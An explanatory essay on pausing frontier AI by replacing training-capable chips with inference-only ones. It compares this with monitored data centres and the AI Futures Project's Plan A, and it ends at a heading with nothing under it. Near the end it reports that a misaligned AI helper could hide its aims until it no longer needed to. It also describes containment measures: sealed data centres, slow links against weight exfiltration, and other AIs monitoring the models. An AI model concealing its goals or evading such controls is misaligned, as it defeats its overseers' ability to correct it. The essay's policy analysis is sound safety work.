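# Pausing frontier AI through chip production: ending training-capable chips while allowing inference-only chips

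## Training, inference and the supply of AI chips

A pause on frontier AI would be a period in which nobody trains a model more capable than the best existing ones. Governments could try to bring one about through laws on AI companies or by inspecting the computers those companies use. Some proposals would restrict the hardware instead. Factories would stop making chips that can train large models, and owners would convert or retire the ones they already have. Chips that can only run finished models would stay legal.

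Many people who want a pause fear that AI systems more capable than humans would escape human control and could kill everyone, and they think nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) argues for preparing before this fear is generally shared, because governments that wait may no longer be able to stop AI development at all.

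### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word in a text. Given "put the kettle on the", the computer multiplies and adds its way through the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next word, perhaps high for "stove" and very low for "piano". During training, software compares that prediction with the word that actually followed in the source text, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It does this over trillions of words. During inference, such as when someone uses a chatbot, the computer only makes the prediction and shows the user a word, leaving the weights unchanged. New abilities in the model itself therefore come from training, although users can get more out of a finished model by running it for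 longer or giving it better tools.

Training starts with pretraining, the next-word exercise just described, on text that comes largely from the internet. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software, and a grader (a person, a test program or another model) scores each attempt. The weights then shift so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the weights change only afterwards, so a rule that permits inference and forbids training is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) places both stages in a model's development phase and contrasts that with deployment, when many copies of the finished model run at once.

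This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The largest known training run listed by the research group Epoch AI is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need two months. Real clusters would take longer because they run well below full speed. More recent runs are probably larger, since the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

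Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one copy of it takes only a few. Plans for a pause concentrate on training mainly because of this gap, since a ban on running a dangerous model would have to cover every small cluster in the world.

At present, the same chips do both training and inference. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to serve its customers. Those chips had earlier been used to train models, according to *The Inference Shift* (2026) in the technology newsletter Stratechery. Training and inference place different demands on a chip's memory and its interconnect (the links through which chips exchange data while working on one job), and a hardware-based pause depends on whether engineers can use that difference to prevent training.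 For now, developers move capacity freely between the two. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of the research computing went to experiments, and less went to final training runs.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia is the leading designer, followed by Google (which calls its chips TPUs), and then by Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Designing an advanced chip, the first step in making it, takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The result is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout.

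Most chip designers own no factory and send their design files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC has also invested in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with extreme ultraviolet light, and other machines etch the pattern, add material and prepare the surface for the next layer. The features are smaller than a virus. The extreme ultraviolet machines weigh about 165 tons each, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

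The processor needs memory beside it so that a model's weights can reach the arithmetic units very quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make almost all of this high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies as the most expensive component of the chip. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor on a common base in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the supply of processors, limited output in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This helps a government that wants fewer AI chips but as many phones as before, because phones also need advanced processors but do not use high-bandwidth memory.

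The chips go into servers, the servers into racks, and the racks into a data centre with its own cooling and a large power supply. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and the whole facility draws roughly twice what its chips do, so a site with 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

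Only a handful of firms can turn a design into a working chip, and two of the steps have a single supplier. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for regulating computing power on this concentration. Chips are physical objects from a few known factories, so an outsider can count them and keep them from a given buyer, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. The main exception is China. After US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company had its Ascend chips made through a separate manufacturing chain, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. A worldwide pause would need China's agreement more than that of any other country except the United States. Any estimate of how long a pause could last also has to allow for the years a country would need to build a full manufacturing chain of its own.

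### Production and stock

Production is the number of new chips made in a given period, and the chip stock is all the chips already made that still work. A pause that acts on factories would change production immediately but wouldn't affect the existing stock, so its impact depends heavily on how large the stock is relative to production.

Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. In the last quarter of 2025, the five large designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's data graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

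In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the quarterly figure has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Growth in 2023 was faster, at roughly sixfold. Google's chips in 2026 fit the newer trend. Its supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, which *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates is equivalent to 2 million H100s, about twice Google's total three quarters earlier.

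Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The difference comes from an assumption that a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to operation. The number of physical chips sold by then was also about 20 million, by coincidence. If production kept to its trend through 2026, that year's output would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, more than all earlier sales together, and the total sold would pass 50 million by the end of December. This extrapolation could be too high, since Epoch AI sees hints of a slowdown, though they are not yet statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive in volume.

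These numbers are rough. Most of the underlying sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they leave out smaller designers and do not subtract retired chips. The unit also measures only arithmetic, although a chip's usefulness for training or inference depends partly on its memory and interconnect. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for arithmetic capacity.

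The stock of AI chips is also concentrated, though less than production. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The United States has received 72% of what the industry has produced since 2022, and China about 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In December 2025, the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) were using about 6 million H100-equivalents between them to build and serve their models, well under half of what was running worldwide.

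### Where a pause can act

A government can regulate developers by forbidding training runs above a certain number of FLOP, requiring a licence for them, or restricting research that makes training more efficient. Several governments already impose duties on developers whose models exceed a computing threshold. Such rules are quick to pass and cost little to administer while only a few companies can afford a frontier run. However, they depend on honest reporting, and a fixed threshold becomes less effective as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. They are also easy to repeal.

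Monitoring how chips are used adds a physical check. Barnett describes a regime in which states gather every large cluster into known data centres, where devices and inspectors verify that nobody is doing forbidden training. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to ensure they go only to those sites. Existing models could keep running. The regime also includes a training threshold and limits on research. The chips would still be capable of training, so if the inspectors left, their owners could start a training run as soon as they had assembled the data and staff.

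Limits on which chips exist would remove that possibility, at least for new hardware. Governments could halt all AI chip production, or they could ban only training-capable chips, which work efficiently in large linked groups. The second option would still allow inference-only chips, which run models but have designs or locks that make training a frontier model on them impossible or impractical. Sastry and colleagues list one measure of this kind, a physical limit on networking between chips, among their enforcement options. US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China are a partial precedent. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese buyers, including the H20, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* counts as only about 15% of an H100. The restrictions thus changed what factories in Taiwan made, but only for one market, and Nvidia could still sell its best chips elsewhere.

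Supporters of a halt regard chip production as the easy part. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, says stopping the manufacture of new AI chips would be simple because inspectors would have only a few key suppliers to watch. It presents its plan as a first draft, and it comes from the same institute and serves the same cause as Barnett's work, so the two are not independent support for each other. The figures above support its point about suppliers, except for Huawei's separate supply chain.

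The existing stock of chips is a harder problem than new production. Repeating the Grok 4 training run over three months, with chips running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about 160,000 H100s. The stock running at the end of 2025 was large enough for about a hundred such runs at the same time, so even a perfect halt in production would not by itself have prevented any of them.

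## The proposal: end production of training-capable chips and keep inference

In the *Fortune* article *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) uses the name "hardwired" pause for banning only training-capable chips and building inference-only chips instead. The name comes from a research paper that Krueger wrote with a team of 26 researchers. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that informs the public about the risks of AI.

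The new chips would run only approved models, which is a tighter limit than a ban on training. If somebody trained a more capable model in secret, it would not run on the new chips. Some authority would have to keep the list of approved models and decide whether a company may correct or replace a model already in use. One way to build such a chip is to etch a single model's weights into the silicon. The start-up Taalas does this, and AMD said in August that it would buy the company, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

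A standard objection to any pause is that rival governments would carry on in secret. Krueger replies that nobody could use inference-only chips to advance the frontier, even if they stole, seized or smuggled them. A secret project would need either many older chips hidden from inspectors or a secret supply of new ones. Krueger thinks it would be extremely difficult to manufacture chips in secret, and says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

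Krueger also says the plan would not depend on trusting China. This claim is most convincing for chips made after the switch, since their limits stay with them wherever they go. Other governments would still need inspectors or very good intelligence to monitor Huawei's separate supply chain and the chips already in China.

### Earlier versions

Most of the design predates its name. A June 2025 proposal for a global "compute pause button" sought to prevent the training of dangerous AI systems by restricting access to computing power. It combined tamper-proof FLOP caps with model locks and offline licences. Officials would trace chips, components and users through the supply chain, and governments would impose export controls, licensing and production caps. The proposal drew on the precedents of nuclear non-proliferation and vaccine coordination during the pandemic.

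*Keep the Future Human* describes similar controls inside the chip. Each chip could store a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of any cluster. It could also measure how much computation it performs, so that its owner would need new permission after a certain amount of training or inference.

Both schemes leave a chip that can train, with a control on when it may do so. Whoever holds the licensing keys could raise the limit later. A production cap limits how many chips are made without changing what they can do. The hardwired pause builds the restriction into the chip, so new permission would not be enough to restart training.

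Krueger's April 2026 proposal, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, was harsher. It called for taking apart the AI chip supply chain, with TSMC and ASML as the main choke points. It pointed out that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, which has helped the company withstand Chinese industrial espionage. Samsung and Intel were perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and SMIC, China's best manufacturer, was further behind. The November proposal would keep these factories open but change what they make.

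### A pause with no end date

Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty that also has no end date. Countries would prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers could build it safely.

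Another plan gives a rough sense of how long a pause might need to last. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, superintelligence arrives in 2040, a decade later than its authors expect without action by the US and Chinese governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, describes the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, according to the summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. That plan lets AI development continue under supervision, so its timetable does not apply to a hardwired pause. Still, ten years or more is a fair working assumption for a pause whose supporters want time to solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

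Shorter pauses would not give them that time. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher says making AI safe might take a long time, but a plan in which US companies race ahead of China leaves only a couple of months for it. *Stop AI now* likewise says a pause by one country alone would last a few months, or perhaps a few years, before competitors caught up.

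Rules can be enough for a pause of a few months because companies can stop a training run quickly, the politicians who agreed to the pause will probably still be in office, and the stock of chips won't change much. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government forbid companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. To enforce this, officials could require companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside customers. The proposal presents this as a stopgap until better measures allow training to resume.

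Much more can go wrong over ten years. A pause that began in January 2027 would have to last through three US presidential elections by January 2037, and any new government could try to repeal the rules. Output of AI computing power has also been doubling every nine months. If that continued for three more years, factories would make 16 times as much per year as they do now, and a rule against training would have to cover a far larger stock of chips that could be used for it.

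The hardwired pause is supposed to become harder to reverse over time. Owners replace chips that wear out or become too expensive to run compared with newer ones. If every replacement is inference-only, the world's training capacity shrinks each year. Supporters hope that if the agreement then collapsed, nobody could immediately return to frontier training.

### Stopping training and counting the chips

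Krueger proposes the central part of the transition, which is to stop producing training-capable chips and start producing inference-only ones. The order of the steps here, and the details of who would carry them out, are reconstructed from Krueger's proposal and from proposals for verifying international AI agreements.

Governments would first have to ban large training runs, since existing chips could still carry them out. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and Krueger wants the Congress that convenes in 2027 to enact a pause. The AI Futures Project's inference-only rule could serve as the ban on training, although it is meant there as a stopgap until supervised training can resume. Officials would check how each company divided its computing between customers and research. People could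 keep using every existing model and might get faster service as companies moved chips from research to inference.

Next, inspectors would count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple method that countries could adopt immediately, in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. A more advanced method would use a mechanism on each chip to prove its location remotely. Inspections require a government to let foreigners into some of its most valuable facilities, and they can only cover the sites that inspectors know about. The 2025 treaty proposal therefore discusses how to find existing chips and includes a plan to introduce its controls in stages.

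Very small sites could stay outside the system. One suggested limit is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about 2,500 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. Larger gaps in the count matter more, because even if inspectors found 99.9% of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would still be missing, and Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000.

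### Changing what the factories make

Taiwan would have to act because TSMC is there, South Korea because of its memory makers, the Netherlands because of ASML, and the United States because it has Nvidia and most of the other large chip designers. China would have to impose the same limits on Huawei and its suppliers. Some of the legal tools already exist, such as the Dutch permit requirement for exporting ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. PauseAI's *building the pause button* reports that these machines also have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Refusing a permit affects only future deliveries, so halting production at existing factories would require either cooperation from their host governments or use of the switches.

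Supporters have good reason to think a halt is feasible because there are so few suppliers to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, recommends halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, with a halt to all new chips as a last resort. It also judges that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today because making them requires such a large and complex plant. But Barnett warns that a new manufacturing method could one day remove the need for huge factories. *We need a hardware moratorium now* prefers limits on production to limits on use because a data centre is easier to hide than a chip factory.

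This evidence applies more directly to a complete halt than to a hardwired pause. If a factory is supposed to be idle, inspectors only need to confirm that it isn't producing anything. In a hardwired pause, the production lines keep running, and the same machines can make either kind of chip. Inspectors would probably have to compare the design files that reach TSMC with an approved design and take finished chips apart to see whether they match. They would also need to track the supply of high-bandwidth memory to make sure none went into forbidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, AI 2040 also includes auditors in chip factories, so some people who favour a different kind of slowdown also support inspection at this stage.

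Phones and laptops would stay on sale as before, though that might change if training became efficient enough to run on them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a world approaching that point would modify phone and laptop chips so they could not train AI. One reader objected strongly to locks that would control what people can do on their own computers. A pause limited to data-centre chips avoids this dispute as long as frontier training needs thousands of them.

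Factories would then move to inference-only designs. Companies already make specialised chips for inference. Nvidia says a server rack based on its Groq 3 LPX design is in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. However, a chip that is good at inference may still be capable of training, and one that is not may have to be designed from scratch, which would take at least a year.

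That makes the timing difficult. If governments stopped training-capable production at once, the world might get few or no new AI chips for a year, and the industry would lose much of its income while governments needed its cooperation. If they waited until the new designs were ready, factories would add another year of training-capable chips to the stock, or about 33 million H100-equivalents at the rate projected for 2026. Governments could reduce the problem by ordering the new designs before the halt, or by allowing existing inference products for a limited time under close inspection.

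### Converting or retiring the stock

Krueger discusses replacing existing AI chips with inference-only ones. This could happen fairly quickly once the new chips were available. If the existing stock is about 50 million H100-equivalents and factories made inference-only chips at the 2026 rate, they would match that stock in about 18 months. Owners would hand over each old chip for destruction when its replacement arrived, and inspectors would check serial numbers against the earlier count.

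Compensation would be expensive. If Anyone Builds It puts the price of an H100 at around $30,000 in 2025, so a site with 100,000 of them would have held about $3 billion worth of chips. Governments might therefore prefer to convert recent chips and destroy only the older ones. A standard retrofit kit would make this easier. Technicians would install and seal the same parts in every server at each data centre, and inspectors would later check for broken seals. This kit is a reconstruction from two MIRI projects on verifying existing data centres.

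The first component would limit the interconnect. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* considers capping the rate at which chips, or groups of chips, exchange data. Large-scale training needs much more traffic among chips than inference does, and needs it continuously. A suitable cap would therefore obstruct training while still letting servers answer users' questions. Whether the cap can stop a determined developer depends on how well training methods adapt to slow connections.

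A monitoring system could cover what the cap misses. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one in which the operator of a data centre commits to a record of the work its chips have done. Auditors then pick random samples from the record and repeat the calculations on separate machines to see whether the results agree. This could let them distinguish inference from training and confirm that the site runs only approved models. Other safeguards include isolating the site from outside networks and wiping memory.

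Neither measure changes the processor, which could still train models if someone removed the equipment. A retrofitted site is therefore closer to a monitored data centre than to one full of new inference-only chips, and would need inspections for as long as the old processors remained. Retrofitting makes most sense as a temporary way to keep services running until replacements arrive. Customers would keep access to approved models, but researchers who use AI chips to train smaller systems for science or medicine could no longer do so unless governments reserved some capacity for them.

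### Ending the pause

The 2025 treaty proposal's condition, that developers can build superintelligence safely, does not specify what would count as proof. Governments would need to agree on a test, such as a method for checking a model's aims before it becomes dangerous, and on who decides whether a developer has passed. They could lift the pause in stages, first allowing a small number of training-capable chips in a jointly supervised facility and expanding production only if the work there went well. This staged approach is again a reconstruction. The public would continue to use the approved models until the governments reached a decision.

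Ending the pause by agreement would also be slow, because designers would have to return to training-capable chips, factories would have to produce them, and data centres would have to install enough for a frontier run. Supporters see this delay as an advantage, since it would give governments time to reconsider. It would be a disadvantage if a country had an urgent, legitimate reason to train a new model, such as defending against an AI system developed in secret.

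### Why supporters would keep inference

The simplest reason to keep inference is that people already depend on AI services. A pause that switched off chatbots, coding tools and business software would do large, immediate harm to people who had nothing to do with frontier development. Krueger says a hardwired pause could work without "tanking the U.S. economy", and continued inference makes that claim plausible. Developers would still have products to sell, and could improve the tools around a model while its weights stayed the same.

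Chip companies would also keep much of their market. The five leading developers used about 6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If they all devoted half their computing to research, as OpenAI did, a ban on training would have removed the need for about 3 million, or a little under a fifth of the total. This estimate is rough, because other companies also train models and the split has probably changed since. But it suggests that the industry could lose its orders for frontier research and still have substantial sales. Orders to replace the old stock would add more for the first year or two.

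This leads to a political argument for the design. A total ban on AI chips would give TSMC, the memory makers, cloud companies and millions of users a reason to demand its repeal. Under a hardwired pause, many of these companies could continue with a modified version of their business. Owners of old chips would also be less tempted to keep them illegally if they could buy legal ones that ran the same services more cheaply.

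The argument is weaker for the companies at the frontier. Their investors expect better models, and if developers could sell only their existing models, competition might push prices down. Chip makers might prefer the pause to a total ban but still lobby for a return to training-capable chips, which they could sell to more customers. Keeping inference would therefore leave fewer parties with a strong reason to end the pause, but it would give the most powerful ones little reason to defend it.

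A hardwired pause would also be reversible, because it would leave TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and their skilled workers in place. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that replicating the advanced chip supply chain would take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. That estimate applies to a country that has no such supply chain, or to a world that has dismantled its own. The countries that control the existing supply chain could return to making training-capable chips much sooner.

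## Rival designs: monitored data centres or no advanced chips at all

The hardwired pause lies between two other ways of using chips to restrict AI. One lets factories keep making chips that can train AI and relies on inspectors to check how owners use them, which keeps open options that a hardwired pause would close. The other stops the manufacture of advanced AI chips and, in its harshest version, dismantles factories and machines that a hardwired pause would leave in place.

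### A halt enforced by inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the draft treaty that Barnett and three MIRI colleagues, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval from the treaty's authorities, who would monitor them, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

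The upper limit is a five-hundredth of the computing xAI used for Grok 4. It would also have ruled out models that took much less computing, such as DeepSeek's R1 (about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10<sup>24</sup>). Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the model becomes dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect better methods and data to produce more capability from the same amount of computing each year. Governments could change both numbers later.

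A low limit means inspectors have to check small sites as well as large ones. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in about a month. Even 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in 18 days, though they would need five years to reach the upper one.

The draft therefore adopts the regime that Barnett describes, with nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities and new ones tracked from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Monitors at each site would first determine whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

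The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. A rule about chips cannot restrict research. If somebody found a way to train a dangerous model with 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, both thresholds would be too high, as would any hardware limit that still allowed a run of that size. But a research ban would require governments to police what scientists study, which is harder than inspecting a data centre and easier to abuse.

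The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council small enough to change the rules quickly. Other countries would join for security and access to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

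None of this requires a new kind of chip. The draft sets out stages from the present situation to the full agreement, so governments could begin with the controls they can already operate. A hardwired pause, by contrast, would need at least a year to produce chip designs that don't exist yet. Under the draft, people could also keep using today's models, and a hospital or university could still train a small one, which inference-only chips would not allow.

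The obvious weakness of this design is how long it might have to work. Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last decades, and the monitored sites would hold chips that could train a frontier model the whole time. They think their design would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and useful new AI systems, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

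Harack (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, judges that states could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years with a serious effort. The prospects are worse for AI in mobile devices, above all weapons, where detailed regulation faces severe political obstacles. Harack recommends spending on verification early, since cheaper and less intrusive methods would make governments more willing to sign.

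### Plan A: train more slowly, in the open

The AI Futures Project would also rely on monitored data centres, but it would allow training to continue inside them. Its scenario, AI 2040, came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner must choose among several plans. Under Plan D, American companies race ahead. Under Plan C, they spend some of their lead on safety, and under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. Plan S is a shutdown, and Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends, is a deal with China.

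Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the deal on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would jointly control new chips by ordering designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would check compliance. They would also trace the chips already sold and move nearly all of them into declared data centres that the other side could inspect, though the scenario's authors expect a small share to stay hidden. Neither government would have to trust the other, because each could see what the other's chips were doing.

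Alexander says engineers could have the monitoring equipment ready in one to two years, though he is not a neutral judge, because he has recommended grants to organisations building it. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. For a site with $3 billion worth of chips, that is at least $3 million to $30 million.

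From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train better models under a ceiling on capabilities. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. The governments would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, once models roughly matched the best human experts. Superintelligence would follow in 2040, but that date is illustrative, because the pause could continue for as long as nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe.

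Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, but their conversations with customers would stay private. This is meant to help outside researchers spot dangerous practices or hidden biases, and to keep any company or country from building up a large secret lead. The MIRI draft takes nearly the opposite approach and restricts the most dangerous research.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, readers argued about whether to keep new AI methods secret. One commenter favoured secrecy, and pointed out that the United States has restricted publication of sensitive radar research since the Second World War. The commenter proposed placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, and letting only people with security clearance learn of new methods. Another participant objected that if only the two governments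 knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other had. A scenario author added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous the models were. Publication also has a drawback, because anyone with hidden chips could use a published method.

A moving ceiling gives the governments something new to argue about every year. The AI Futures Project imagines one such dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. The economic value would be huge, but safety checks at that point rely on studying a model before release, and a model that kept learning could later acquire abilities that nobody had tested. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure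 for settling such conflicts. A fixed ban avoids most of these conflicts, as does a hardwired pause, at least for chips that physically cannot change a model's weights.

Plan A and the hardwired pause differ most in how many training-capable chips they leave in the world. Under a hardwired pause, the number falls every year. Under Plan A, the world's total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The paper compares this build-up to filling a city with flammable material while fighting a fire.

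The scenario addresses this problem through one of its four principles, that progress should be reversible. If the deal collapsed, the chips built since it began would be destroyed. Each government might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the new data centres could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kyle Corbitt, a reader quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, however good the economics. The hardwired pause pursues the same aim more simply, by not building training-capable chips.

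In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until China signs, but Kokotajlo has already changed that part of the plan. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the United States should probably have started with serious rules at home, since there is plenty of domestic demand for them and China would be more likely to join a system that was already working. Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, so slowing one slows both. This is more optimistic than MIRI's estimate of six months, which implies that a unilateral pause would help the nearest competitor. If Kokotajlo is right, a single government could begin any of these designs, including a hardwired pause, at less risk to itself.

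### Why Plan A's authors want AI to help

A hardwired pause would stop new models and give researchers time. The AI Futures Project thinks time alone is not enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably be too short if only humans worked on it, but that a few years might be enough with a billion AI researchers of human ability thinking at 100 times human speed.

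Those figures would amount to 100 billion researcher-years of thinking every year. Even if most of it were useless, the rest would far exceed what human researchers could do. Actual progress would increase by much less, however, because experiments take time and people would have to check the results before trusting them.

Kokotajlo accepts that the helpers might themselves be misaligned, and says a capable model could recognise that its aims differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. The plan therefore does not depend on trusting the models. Developers would keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices as they left, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and refer suspicious behaviour to humans. The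 authors think these measures would contain a system about as able as the best human experts, but say they would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan pauses development before that point.

Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks the research itself would go wrong. In a comment that *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future anyone has written, but predicts that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. The right conclusion might be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and Soares doubts that people who had come so far would accept it. The objection is hard to dismiss because Plan A would give its researchers enormous rewards for concluding that the next step was safe.

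The authors have other reasons to keep developing AI. They expect any agreement to break down eventually, as arms-control treaties have, so they want to finish the work while the agreement lasts. Hidden projects would slowly advance, and better chips and methods would bring dangerous training within reach of smaller groups. Alexander adds that AI might help with other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a long delay would leave in place.

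The scenario also projects that the US economy will roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans will have paid work by 2036, with a public dividend based on AI computing supporting everyone else. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. These projections come from people who already believe AI will change everything, and critics of the scenario find them wildly optimistic. But even a smaller yearly payment from a slowdown would give voters a reason to defend it, whereas a complete halt would only spare them a disaster.

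Under a hardwired pause, researchers could use the approved models for alignment work, on as many inference-only chips as factories could supply. But they could not train a better assistant, or retrain a model to test whether a safety method works, unless governments set aside some older chips for them. How much this matters depends on how useful the models already are when the pause begins. A later start would give researchers more help from models, but it would also mean more danger before the pause.

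The AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like its Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Kokotajlo also encourages engineers to develop inference-only retrofit kits, so the disagreement with supporters of a hardwired pause is more about how to use such hardware than whether to build it.

### Stopping everything

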